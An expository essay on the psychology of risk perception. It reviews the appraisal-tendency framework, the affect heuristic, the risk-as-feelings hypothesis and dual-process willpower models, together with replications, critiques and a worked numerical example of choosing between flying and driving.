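After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and other colleagues tested the framework on a danger that people were actually worried about. In a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, fear increased estimates of risk and plans to take precautions, while anger reduced both. Emotions people already had and emotions the researchers induced both had these effects. Men's estimates were less pessimistic than women's. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that people who were mainly angry also supported tougher policies than people who were mainly afraid.

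This is far better evidence than a questionnaire completed by 97 students, because the sample was large and varied and the researchers induced some of the emotions themselves. But the emotions were reactions to the attacks, and the risks included further attacks, so the feelings were closer to integral than incidental. An angry person may have been thinking about the attackers and how to stop them, and a frightened person about the victims. The experiment shows that the kind of bad feeling people have affects how they estimate risk, but it is weaker evidence that they carry an appraisal from one situation to an unrelated one, as the commuters are supposed to do.

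### A registered replication with mixed results

The first close replication of the 2001 studies was published more than twenty years later. Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three studies in a single online survey of 780 Americans. It was a registered report, so reviewers had accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. Lu and colleagues wanted a larger test partly because some of the original p values were 0.055 and 0.08, which Lerner and Keltner had defended by using one-tailed tests. Another reason was that Lerner and Keltner had kept only students with extreme scores in the study of ambiguous events, which discards information about everyone else.

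The new participants completed questionnaires on fear, anger and happiness. They then rated their chances of experiencing 23 events relative to similar people, on a scale from −4 to 4, and chose between programmes in a version of the disease problem with 600,000 lives at stake. The table shows how much each outcome changes with each extra point on an emotion scale, holding the other two emotions constant. The emotion scales differ, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable across columns.

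| Outcome | Fear | Anger | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about all events | −0.21 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Optimism about good events | −0.19 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Optimism about bad events | −0.22 | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| Optimism about ambiguous events | −0.36 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Optimism about unambiguous events | −0.14 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Preference for the gamble | −0.08 (not significant) | 0.42 | 0.14 |

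Much of this agrees with Lerner and Keltner's results. Fearful people were more pessimistic and happy people more optimistic. Angrier people were more optimistic overall and about ambiguous events, and they were more willing to gamble with lives. But fearful people were no less willing to gamble than anyone else. The original results also suggested that angrier people would be more pessimistic about unambiguous events, but they weren't.

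Lu and colleagues did not find the predicted relationship between fear and gambling. The correlation between fear and preference for the gamble was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. That interval excludes a correlation of 0.12, which they had set as the smallest that interested them, so even a weak relationship of that size is unlikely, at least between a general tendency to be fearful and a hypothetical choice about other people's lives.

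The results for anger support the framework less than the first row of the table suggests. Before adjustment, angrier people were slightly more pessimistic overall, with a correlation of −0.15. Anger was associated with optimism only when Lu and colleagues held fear and happiness constant. The adjustment is legitimate because angry people also tend to be fearful and unhappy, and the framework concerns anger itself. But without knowing how fearful or happy a person is, anyone who predicts optimism from that person's angry temperament will be wrong more often than right.

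A bigger difficulty is that anger went with more optimism about good events but more pessimism about bad ones. At the same levels of fear and happiness, angrier people gave higher ratings to their chances of both good events, such as gaining statewide recognition, and bad events, such as accidents and illnesses. Risk ordinarily means the chance of something bad, and on that measure anger worked in the same direction as fear, as a theory based on valence would predict. Angry people may simply tend to give any event a higher rating than calmer people do, which would explain the whole pattern.

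This also casts some doubt on the result for ambiguous events. When Lu and colleagues used their own participants' ratings to decide which events were ambiguous, anger was again associated with optimism about those events. But six of the seven ambiguous events were good ones, such as receiving an award or a doubled income, compared with only five of the 16 unambiguous events. The apparent effect of ambiguity may therefore come partly from asking about good events.

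Lu and colleagues added hope to the survey because it is pleasant, like happiness, but supposedly goes with uncertainty and low control, like fear. If appraisals matter more than valence, hopeful people should be pessimistic about ambiguous events, but they were optimistic. I do not count this heavily against the framework, because the hope questionnaire comes from a theory that defines hope partly as a sense of agency in reaching one's goals. People who score highly on it may feel more in control than most.

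Chambers (2024), in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, approved the completed replication report for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews such studies. One reviewer, Maximilian Primbs, called the replication partially successful and wanted more discussion of what the results meant for the framework. The evidence does seem mixed. However, the replication did not repeat Lerner and Keltner's experiment with induced emotions or the experiment on terrorism, and the claim that anger makes dangers seem smaller now depends mainly on those experiments.

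### The affect heuristic

A person can also have feelings about the hazard itself. Many people dislike nuclear power and like solar power, and these integral feelings seem to influence their beliefs about both. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people have good and bad associations with such things and consult their overall impression when judging them. They called this the affect heuristic. It saves effort because noticing that one dislikes nuclear power is easier than weighing reactor safety, waste storage and electricity prices.

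The affect heuristic is close to affect-as-information, since in both cases people answer a hard question by consulting a feeling. With the affect heuristic, though, the feeling is about the thing they are judging, so they don't need to misattribute it. The term "risk as feelings" can cause confusion. *Risk Perception and Affect* uses it for people's intuitive reactions to danger, and describes reliance on those reactions as the affect heuristic. Loewenstein and colleagues' risk-as-feelings hypothesis also covers people whose fear conflicts with their judgement of a risk, while the affect heuristic is about how feelings produce the judgement.

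The main evidence that feelings change estimates of risk comes from surveys, in which people who think something is riskier usually think it is less beneficial. They rate cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse. This is puzzling because high risk and high benefit probably go together to some extent in reality. Very useful activities can be dangerous or safe, but people tend to ban or abandon activities that are dangerous and useless.

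The affect heuristic explains this by tracing people's ratings of risk and benefit to the same feeling. Someone who likes mobile phones uses that feeling to judge both, and so rates the risks low and the benefits high, while someone who dislikes them does the opposite. Ali Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that the relationship between the two ratings depended on how much people liked the activity overall. But they couldn't rule out that people were calculating a net figure. Someone rating the risk of X-rays, for example, might subtract the benefits without relying on feelings.

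Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test their explanation. In one, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. Half the students had only 5.2 seconds for each item, timed by an on-screen clock. The researchers expected these students to have less opportunity to analyse and to rely more on their feelings, which should strengthen the negative relationship between risk and benefit ratings.

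The average ratings of the 23 items hardly help to show whether feelings shape judgments of risk and benefit. These averages correlated at −0.80 in the hurried group and −0.75 in the unhurried group, but much of this came from cigarettes and solar power, and a well-informed analyst might also rate cigarettes as dangerous and useless. A more revealing test is whether students who thought a particular item was riskier also thought it was less beneficial. For alcoholic drinks, this correlation was −0.71 among hurried students and 0.07 among unhurried students. The average of these single-item correlations across all 23 items was −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the unhurried group.

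Hurrying seemed to strengthen the relationship, although the effect fell just short of significance in an analysis that calculated a correlation for each student. The size of the effect is a little surprising, because the hurried students spent about 4.4 seconds on each risk rating, compared with 5.5 seconds for students with no time limit. A shortage of time may also make people rely on any simple summary of a thing, not necessarily a feeling.

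In the other experiment, just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits and described them as high or low. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that a text about safety contains no information about usefulness, so it shouldn't change an analytical reader's rating of the benefits. But if the text gave a reader a warmer feeling about nuclear power, that feeling should change the benefit rating too.

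After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits. Across four kinds of text and three technologies, changes in the two ratings correlated at −0.75.

Individual students were much less consistent than you would expect from this figure. The texts moved the intended rating in the intended direction in only half of the cases. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23%, and stayed the same in 31%.

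### The effect replicates, but its cause is uncertain

Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information experiment with 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. They used the original texts and technologies, and a statistical model that accounted for each person rating all three technologies. The correlations between changes in the two ratings were −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British. The average changes, on the same ten-point scale, were as follows:

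| Text | Rating it did not discuss | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. Telling people that a technology had few benefits made them think it less beneficial but not riskier. Finucane and colleagues' own results had shown signs of the same exception for food preservatives and nuclear power.

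Efendić and colleagues suggest that information about low benefits may not arouse much feeling. The texts make this plausible. The high-risk text on nuclear power covers Chernobyl, radioactive waste and plutonium, whereas the low-benefit text explains that wind turbines and energy conservation could do the same job, which will upset few readers. The researchers also suggest that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, and that this knowledge may cancel out the effect of any bad feeling.

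We cannot choose between these explanations without knowing how the texts made people feel, and neither experiment established that feelings linked the two ratings. Efendić and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their exploratory analysis, a text's effect on the rating of the attribute it did not discuss depended on how much it had changed the rating of the one it did. We would expect this if people inferred the benefits from the risks, as the paper's title suggests. People may also have calculated a net figure. Someone who has just read about radioactive waste and must say how beneficial nuclear power is to society might reasonably count the waste against it. The explanation may even be purely verbal, since people could take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

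Efendić and colleagues measured the mood of their American participants, which gives a little evidence about feelings. The negative relationship between risk and benefit was slightly stronger among people in a more pleasant mood. This would fit Schwarz's view that people in good moods rely more on mental shortcuts. But an earlier experiment found that a bad mood strengthened the relationship, and few people in the replication felt bad, so we can't tell from the replication how bad moods affect it.

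### Feelings or examples?

The availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in the 1970s, is the strongest alternative to feelings as an explanation of risk judgements. People who use it judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A woman whose two uncles had heart attacks may think heart attacks are common because she remembers her uncles, not because she dreads heart attacks.

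In a 2021 paper, Efendić and colleagues compared the two explanations and reported that manipulating what people recalled had a stronger effect on their judgements of risk than manipulating affect. This is a serious challenge to the affect heuristic. The link that studies find between dread and perceived risk may be due to memorable examples, which are often also unpleasant.

But recall can't easily explain why Johnson and Tversky's story about one kind of death raised estimates for unrelated kinds. Examples may also influence people partly through the feelings attached to them. Finucane and colleagues had already raised this possibility in 2000, noting that the reasons that come to mind may themselves carry good or bad associations. Remembering an uncle's heart attack gives the woman an example and also frightens her.

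An experiment after the 2004 Asian tsunami suggests that the two processes can work together. Researchers reminded some people of the disaster, which made them judge risks to be greater. They also varied how easily thoughts came to mind. This ease affected how much people's feelings influenced their judgements, and people whose thoughts came easily perceived greater risks.

Affect-as-information blurs the contrast further. Schwarz's experiment on assertiveness suggested that people can use ease of recall as information, much as they use a mood. Someone who thinks plane crashes are common because one comes to mind quickly may therefore also be relying on a feeling, though one of ease rather than fear.

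## How can fear lead people to act against their own assessment of a risk?

A driver whose car skids on ice may know that she should steer into the skid and still slam on the brakes. Fear changes what she does without raising her estimate of the danger, whereas the sad stories in Johnson and Tversky's experiments did raise people's estimates of risk. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, had already observed that people often act against their self-interest "in full knowledge that they are doing so". He was describing the effects of states such as hunger, pain and sexual arousal, and cases such as the addict who relapses. The risk-as-feelings hypothesis makes a similar claim about fear.

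### The model, arrow by arrow

Loewenstein and colleagues present the hypothesis as a diagram. For the woman who must fly or drive to a wedding, it starts with the outcomes she anticipates, such as arriving rested or dying in a crash, and the probabilities she gives them. Arrows run from both to her cognitive evaluation, her considered assessment of each option, as they would in a diagram of expected utility theory.

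More arrows run from the same outcomes and probabilities to her feelings, which respond differently and are much less sensitive to probability. Her feelings also have their own inputs, such as how vividly she imagines a crash, how soon the flight leaves and what mood she was already in.

How people assess a risk and how they feel about it also influence each other. If a passenger learns that her airline has a poor safety record, the news may frighten her, and her fear may then make a crash seem more likely. The fear and the assessment can keep reinforcing each other. According to one theory of panic attacks, fearful thoughts produce bodily sensations such as a racing heart, and the sensations make the person more afraid. Loewenstein and colleagues think public panics work in a similar way. Someone hears a frightening rumour and starts to hyperventilate, and the people watching become anxious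 too.

Feelings influence how people evaluate risks, which is a problem for the hypothesis. If fear always raised the woman's estimate of the danger, she would soon believe that flying was the riskier option, and her fear would no longer conflict with her judgment. People can act against their own assessment only if fear sometimes leaves that assessment mostly unchanged. The clearest evidence that it does comes from people with anxiety disorders, who, in the psychologist David Barlow's words, are typically "well aware that there is little or nothing to fear".

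In the last steps of the risk-as-feelings model, evaluation and feelings lead to behaviour, which produces outcomes. Loewenstein and colleagues deliberately write "behavior" where their diagrams of consequentialist theories have "decision". Braking on ice is hardly a decision in the usual sense, and neither is an agoraphobic person's inability to leave the house.

Few psychologists would object to most of this, but Loewenstein and colleagues single out two claims as more controversial. One is that feelings can arise without any evaluation of the situation beyond basic perception. The other is that feelings partly mediate the effect of evaluation on behaviour, so that knowing about a danger changes what people do partly by making them afraid.

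### Can fear arise without an evaluation?

A sudden noise can frighten people well before they work out what made it. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux offered an anatomical explanation. Signals from the ears and eyes pass through the thalamus, which processes them crudely, and then reach the cortex, which analyses them in detail. LeDoux and his colleagues showed that the thalamus also connects directly to the amygdala, a small structure that helps to produce responses to threats. A rough signal could therefore set off a reaction before the cortex had identified its cause.

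Loewenstein and colleagues also cite experiments that induced fear without going through the senses. Injections of procaine, a drug that activates the amygdala, gave people feelings of panic, which disturbed them because nothing seemed to have caused the panic. When researchers electrically stimulated the amygdala and related areas, people reported a sense of foreboding, which one described as "Somebody is now chasing me".

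Neuroscientists have since revised this picture. In 2010, Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs argued that the direct path probably doesn't have the special role in human vision that many researchers had given it, because signals can also reach the amygdala quickly through several routes in the cortex. LeDoux also changed his account. In a 2016 article with the psychiatrist Daniel Pine, he distinguished the circuits that control defensive reactions, such as freezing and a racing heart, from those that produce the conscious feeling of fear, which he attributes mainly to the cortex. On this view, the direct path might help explain why the driver's foot hits the brake, but not why she feels afraid.

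The main argument of risk-as-feelings is compatible with the revision. A woman looking at an airline's booking page has to understand what she is reading before it can frighten her, so her fear must involve her cortex. Loewenstein and colleagues described the emotional influences in their model as "not cortically mediated", which now looks too strong. But their main argument only requires feelings to respond to different things from assessments, and this could happen even if both depended on the cortex.

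### Do people act on what they know or on what they feel?

If knowing about a danger deters people partly by making them afraid, people who understand a danger but can't feel afraid of it should take more risks. The physicians Walter Freeman and James Watts described patients somewhat like this in 1942. After frontal lobotomies, operations that cut connections in the front of the brain, the patients could still imagine future events and often had lively emotions, but imagining an event no longer seemed to make them feel emotion about it. They were impulsive and seemed "confined to what is here and now".

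Damasio and his colleagues later reported a similar problem in brain-damaged patients who played a gambling game. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that none of this work proves that missing emotions caused the risky behaviour, because the surgery or injury may also have damaged other abilities. Their evidence about psychopaths is inconsistent. Older experiments found that psychopaths reacted less than other people to the prospect of an electric shock, but a 1999 study of prisoners found no difference in fear or trait anxiety between psychopaths and other inmates.

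Studies of how people choose for others avoid the complications of studying people with brain damage. In a 1995 working paper, Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman asked people to choose between safer and riskier options. Anxious people tended to choose the safer options for themselves, but anxiety made no detectable difference when people chose for a hypothetical other person. If anxiety worked only by raising estimates of risk, anxious people should have been cautious in both cases, since the danger is the same whoever faces it.

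I find this more persuasive than the evidence from lobotomies. But a consequentialist could reply that an anxious person may expect to lie awake worrying until the outcome is known, count that against the risky option, and reasonably assume that someone else would worry less.

Christopher Hsee and Elke Weber found that students mostly preferred a certain gain to a risky one, and expected a particular student sitting across the room to feel much the same. But they expected the average student on campus to be closer to indifferent about risk. Hsee and Weber suggested that people can imagine someone they can see sharing their fear, but find it hard to attribute fear to an average.

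For the 2001 article, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this explanation on 115 college students. The students imagined discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, when their only alternative to staying in the taxi was to walk five miles. They rated from 0 to 5 how worried they would be if they stayed and how likely they would be to get out, then predicted the same ratings for the average student at their university.

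The students thought they would be more worried than the average student (3.71 against 3.16) and more likely to get out of the taxi (2.93 against 2.39). Students who predicted a larger difference in worry also tended to predict a larger difference in the likelihood of getting out, with a correlation of 0.58. Statistically, the first difference accounts for about a third of the variation in the second.

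The result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits several others. Students who consider themselves more sensible than their peers would probably give themselves higher ratings on both questions. So would students who think a crash is likely and suspect that others haven't realised it. The published account includes no question about the chance of a crash, and without one we can't separate the students' fear from their assessment of the danger. The students also weren't in a taxi when they answered.

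Teenagers may be a better example of the same assessment leading to different behaviour. Two studies published in 1993 found few differences between adolescents and adults in how likely they thought the bad consequences of risky behaviour were. This counts against the popular explanation that teenagers take risks because they think nothing bad will happen to them. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest, only as an idea for further research, that adolescents may instead picture the consequences less vividly and so fear them less.

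### Vivid dangers

Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross illustrated the effect of vividness with two descriptions of the same death. In the first, Jack suffers fatal injuries in a car accident. In the second, a lorry rolls onto his car and crushes his skull. The second is much more upsetting, although Jack dies in both.

Mental images also affect the body. People who say they form vivid images salivate more when they think about their favourite food, and are better at raising their heart rate by imagining things. If fear is partly a response to such images, people should be more afraid of a danger they can picture clearly, even when they know it is no more likely than another.

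In an example from insurance, Eric Johnson and his colleagues found in 1993 that people would pay more for flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance covering death from "all possible causes", even though the second policy covers terrorism as well as everything else. In expected utility theory, the wording of a policy shouldn't affect what it is worth.

Loewenstein and colleagues attribute this to the frightening images that terrorism brings to mind. The availability heuristic could also explain it. The word "terrorist" may remind people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked, and so raise their estimate of how likely they are to die. They would then be weighing consequences in the usual way, but with inconsistent probabilities. The experiment shows that people's valuations are inconsistent, but it does not show that fear is the reason.

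Researchers have tried to address this objection by studying natural disasters. Flood insurance is hard to sell even with heavy subsidies, but people who have been through a flood or earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance. This could be because the experience taught them to expect another disaster, but Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues found in 1978 that experience still predicted buying after they accounted for people's expectations. This is better evidence for a separate effect of feelings, although survey questions measure expectations imperfectly, so expectations may still explain part of the link.

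Baba Shiv and Joel Huber tested the effect of mental images experimentally. They asked people to choose between two products, one with an ordinary drawback, such as a higher price, and the other with a worrying one, such as a computer without power protection. The worrying drawback counted for more when people were encouraged to think about their feelings, but not when they were also told to avoid using mental images. Because the experimenters controlled the instructions, differences in past experience can't easily explain this result.

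Fear does not dominate every insurance decision. In *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly ran an online experiment in which people could repeatedly buy insurance against a hurricane. They told participants the probability of a hurricane and the losses it would cause, and said that neither would change. Sixty-three per cent of participants behaved consistently with expected utility theory.

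Homeowners rarely have such exact figures, and an imaginary hurricane is not very frightening. In an earlier study of decisions about protection such as warranties, Robin Hogarth and Kunreuther found that people didn't consider the probability of a breakdown unless somebody supplied it, and talked about peace of mind instead.

Frightening people can also make them less willing to take a precaution. In the 1960s, Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts showed visitors to a state fair one of three films about smoking and lung cancer, designed to arouse low, medium or high fear. The most frightening film led to less smoking than the others, but also to less willingness to have an X-ray. Someone who has become more worried about lung cancer has a good reason to get an X-ray, but the X-ray is frightening too, because it might find cancer.

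### Dangers close at hand

Fear tends to grow as a danger approaches, even if a person's estimate of its likelihood and severity stays the same. In 1971, Shlomo Breznitz warned people that they would receive a strong electric shock in three, six or twelve minutes. Average heart rates were lower in the twelve-minute group than in the other two, which did not differ from each other. In 1976, Alan Monat used waits of one, three and twelve minutes and found that people with shorter waits had faster heart rates, sweated more and reported more anxiety.

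Fear that grows as a threat gets closer is useful in most circumstances. An animal that feared distant predators as much as nearby ones would have little time to eat. Volz and Hertwig (2016) argue that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that their influence is reasonable to the extent that they fit the environment. Fear that peaks at the last minute helps an animal run from a predator, but is less helpful to someone who has promised to give a speech.

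Ned Welch, who co-wrote the 2001 article, tested how timing affects behaviour by offering students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 declined. When the day came, all of them could change their minds. Six of the nine volunteers withdrew, and none of the 49 stepped forward.

There were only nine volunteers, but the direction of the changes is unlikely to be a coincidence. If students who changed their minds had been equally likely to do so in either direction, the chance of all six withdrawing would have been 1 in 64.

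The students' reasons are less clear. Some may have failed to think of a joke, or decided that a dollar wasn't worth the trouble. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope have shown that people give more weight to practical considerations like these as the time to act approaches, whether or not the action is frightening.

Welch's second study addressed this problem by having half the students watch two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* before they first chose. The results were:

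| | No film (30 students) | Film (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of telling the joke, from 0 to 10 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Agreed a week ahead | 33% | 6% |
| Agreed on the day | 13% | 0% |

The film made students more afraid of telling the joke and much less willing to agree to it. It presumably didn't make jokes harder to think of, so practical considerations can't explain the difference. But the percentages again represent very few people, about ten volunteers without the film and two with it. By the day of the joke, about four students who hadn't seen the film and none who had were still willing, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

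It is also unclear which hypothesis the film experiment supports. Fear from a horror film is incidental, so affect-as-information would predict that students mistake it for a reaction to the joke and conclude that telling one is a bad idea. A student who declines for that reason is acting on her assessment, not against it. To show that fear had overridden the students' judgement, Welch would have needed to find some who still thought they should accept the dollar but refused it. The results reported in the 2001 article do not include a measure of what students thought they should do.

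Anticipatory feelings can also make people want a bad event to come sooner. *Risk as Feelings* deals mainly with dangers people can still avoid, but people who can't avoid a loss dread it until it happens. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* argues that this dread is stronger than the pleasure of looking forward to a gain, and that this helps explain why people are less inclined to postpone losses than theories that leave out anticipation predict.

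### Dangers that evolution prepared us for

Cage-raised rats that have never met a cat show fear when they smell cat fur. Other fears require some learning, but animals learn some of them much more readily than others. Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that cage-raised monkeys weren't afraid of snakes at first, but became afraid almost as soon as they saw a wild-reared monkey react fearfully to one. When they watched a tape in which a monkey seemed to react with the same fear to a flower, they did not become afraid of flowers.

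Arne Öhman found something similar in people, who learned to fear pictures of snakes and spiders more readily than pictures of flowers and mushrooms. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that evolution has prepared people to fear some things and not others. People can shrink from a caged snake they know is harmless, and feel no fear of cigarettes and cars even though they know both kill people.

Learned fears are also hard to get rid of. If a tone always comes before a shock, an animal becomes afraid of the tone, then seems to lose that fear when shocks no longer follow it. But the fear can return on its own, and LeDoux found that cutting the connections between the cortex and the amygdala can also bring it back. The cortex apparently suppresses the fear without erasing it. If people work the same way, twenty safe flights might teach a nervous passenger that flying is safe and help her control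 her fear, but the fear could still return.

Evolutionary preparedness has better support as an explanation for the results of the experiments with snakes than for attitudes to modern technology. Evolution could explain why the wedding guest fears planes more than cars, since flying involves heights and an enclosed space, but such explanations are easy to invent afterwards. Cars are enclosed too, and if people feared cars more than planes, the explanation could be that our ancestors had good reason to fear large objects approaching at speed. Passengers' lack of control might explain the fear of flying just as well.

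### Insuring something you love

Feelings about an object can affect insurance decisions too, even when those feelings don't change the risk. Hsee and Kunreuther's *The Affection Effect in Insurance Decisions* (2000) found that the more affection people had for an object, the more willing they were to insure it, even when the compensation was the same.

Suppose two people each own a clock that would sell for $100, and one of the clocks belonged to its owner's grandfather. An insurer will pay $100 if either clock breaks. Losing the grandfather's clock is clearly worse, but the payment can't bring it back, and $100 buys its owner no more than it buys the other person. In standard theory, insurance is worth buying because it pays out when money is especially useful, and grief for a clock doesn't usually make money more useful.

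Hsee and Kunreuther also found that affection for an object made people more willing to go to some trouble to claim a fixed amount of compensation after it had been damaged. This result is hard to attribute to fear, because the loss has already happened. They propose that people value compensation partly as consolation. Someone who buys insurance for this reason is anticipating how she will feel after a loss, and regret theories already include anticipated emotions of this kind. The affection effect therefore counts against theories that consider only money, but gives little support to the more distinctive claim that fear overrides judgement.

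Law and Feldman have designed a replication with extensions that combines several of the original studies in one data collection. The reviewer Rima-Maria Rahal described the hypotheses as testable, in comments reproduced in their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter 395*. Peer Community in Registered Reports accepted the plan in principle before any of the data existed, according to its *Understanding how object-oriented emotional attachment influences economic response to loss* (2023). That acceptance is a judgement about the design, not evidence for or against the effect.

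### The cost of overriding fear

The 2001 diagram allows both evaluation and feelings to affect behaviour, but gives no rule for what happens when they disagree. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2007), in *The Heat of the Moment*, proposed one, and Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, developed it further. In their model, affective processes, which include emotions and drives, favour one option. Deliberative processes, which take account of a person's broader goals, can override that preference, but doing so takes willpower. The value of an option x is

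V(x) = U(x) − h(W, σ) · [M(x*, a) − M(x, a)]

Here U(x) is the person's deliberate assessment of option x. M(x, a) is how strongly her feelings favour it, and a is the intensity of those feelings. The option her feelings favour most is x*, so the term in square brackets is how much less they favour x than x*. h is the effort needed to override each unit of feeling. It falls as her willpower, W, increases, and rises with σ, the other demands on her attention. She chooses the option with the highest V.

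Diederich (2023), in *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices*, gives the rule in a shorter form, V(x) = U(x) + h(W, σ) · M(x, a), which adds a term for feelings instead of subtracting a cost. Both forms lead to the same choice. The shorter one leaves out M(x*, a), which is the same for every option, so removing it changes every V by the same amount.

For risky choices, U is expected utility, Σ p · u. M resembles prospect theory and equals Σ w(p) · v, where v is the utility of an outcome multiplied by a, and also by λ if the outcome is a loss. The weight w(p) jumps as soon as an outcome becomes possible and then rises in a straight line, so very small probabilities all receive about the same weight.

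We can put invented numbers on the wedding example. Suppose dying has a utility of −1,000,000, and the woman believes that her chance of dying is one in a million if she flies and one in 50,000 if she drives. The danger contributes −1 to her assessment of flying and −20 to her assessment of driving. If dealing with the airport has a utility of −9 and a long day of driving has a utility of −10, U is −10 for flying and −30 for driving, so she thinks flying is better by 20 points.

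Her feelings favour driving. Let M be −60 for flying and −10 for driving. With a single value of a for both options, the model could not easily produce this difference, because both crashes have the same utility and their tiny probabilities get almost the same weight. The example therefore assumes that a plane crash arouses about six times as much feeling as a car crash. Using the shorter formula, we get:

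| | Flying | Driving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate assessment, U | −10 | −30 | |
| Affective motivation, M | −60 | −10 | |
| V when h = 0.2 | −22 | −32 | Fly |
| V when h = 0.6 | −46 | −36 | Drive |

Flying gains her 20 points, but she must override a difference of 50 in M to do it, which takes away 50h points. She flies when h is 0.2, because she loses only 10 points, and drives when h is 0.6, because she would lose 30. Her choice changes at h = 0.4. Her beliefs about planes and cars are the same in both cases, and so is her fear.

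Stronger fear can have the same effect as a higher price. Suppose h stays at 0.2, but on the morning of the flight her fear grows until M for flying is −130. V for flying falls to −36, below the −32 for driving. She then cancels a ticket that, by her own assessment, she was right to buy a month earlier. Welch's joke-tellers may have changed their minds in a similar way.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) uses almost the same rule for a dieter choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 and System 2 are common names for fast, automatic processes and slow, deliberate ones. The dieter chooses the smoothie if the cost parameter is at most 2. If the snack is for later, she can resist the doughnut at higher values, because System 1 gives less weight to the future than System 2 does. This suggests that the fearful flyer should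 commit early, perhaps by buying a nonrefundable ticket.

### Is there really a willpower cost?

An economist might object that h · M is just the unpleasantness of being frightened on a plane, which a woman maximising expected utility would already count against flying. Her choice alone can't show which account is right, because both predict it. But only the willpower model predicts that a distracting task would make her more likely to drive, even if it doesn't change the fear she expects to feel on board.

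Experiments on mental load partly test whether feelings are harder to override when people have other things to remember. If they are, people under load should be more susceptible to framing, in which the same outcomes lead to different choices depending on whether they are described as gains or losses. In *Working memory loads differentially influence frame-induced bias and normative choice*, people made risky choices while holding material in memory. Emotionally neutral material produced large, consistent framing effects compared with no load, but emotional material, whether positive or negative, did not reliably increase framing.

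The first result fits the model. The second is harder to reconcile with it, because emotional material also takes up memory and might be expected to arouse feelings. Framing effects may also have less to do with emotion than many researchers assume.

*Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* provides some evidence that self-control has a cost. People who were more inclined to avoid mentally demanding tasks were also less successful at self-control, and both tendencies involved overlapping areas of the prefrontal cortex. But the evidence comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show that raising the cost for one person would change her choice.

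Loewenstein and O'Donoghue also applied their model to poverty. People with little money have to resist spending all day, and if this uses up their willpower, they may give in to small temptations later. The argument assumes that willpower runs down with use, which many psychologists believed in 2007. A 2016 replication in 23 laboratories, led by Martin Hagger, found an effect close to zero. The model could work without this assumption, since distraction can also raise h, but the application to poverty loses much of its support.

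Other models treat the override differently. In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine assume that each additional unit of self-control is harder to exert than the last, and use this to explain several patterns of risky choice that expected utility theory can't. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), System 2 intervenes only when System 1's choice is not good enough. The weight on deliberation can then represent how often a person overrides her first reaction, rather than how much deliberation contributes to each choice. Under this model, a fearful flyer might fly to seven weddings out of ten and drive to the rest, while the 2015 formula predicts the same choice every time unless her circumstances change.

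Diederich doubts that models like the 2015 one describe two systems at all, because they add the two values together, and also criticises them for ignoring time. Psychologists usually describe the affective process as fast and the deliberate one as slow, but the formula doesn't account for how long a person takes to decide. In Diederich's alternative, preference for one option builds up from moment to moment until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. In one version, feelings drive the process first, and deliberation later takes over from the preference they have produced. If a deadline lowers the threshold, the person may choose before deliberation begins. A woman with two minutes to accept a cheap fare might therefore turn it down, even though she would buy the ticket if she had an afternoon to consider it.

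## Do strong feelings make people insensitive to probability?

In their formula, Bhatia and colleagues assume that a one-in-a-million chance of a plane crash has almost the same emotional weight as a one-in-50,000 chance, although the second is 20 times as likely. This assumption fits Loewenstein and colleagues' earlier argument that fear and hope are largely reactions to a mental picture of the outcome, which is the same however likely the outcome is. Someone who imagines winning the state lottery pictures much the same new house whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. But if the prize falls from $10 million to $10,000, the picture changes completely. Feelings should therefore depend on how good or bad an outcome is and on whether it could happen at all, but much less on how likely it is.

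### The emotional account of the weighting curve

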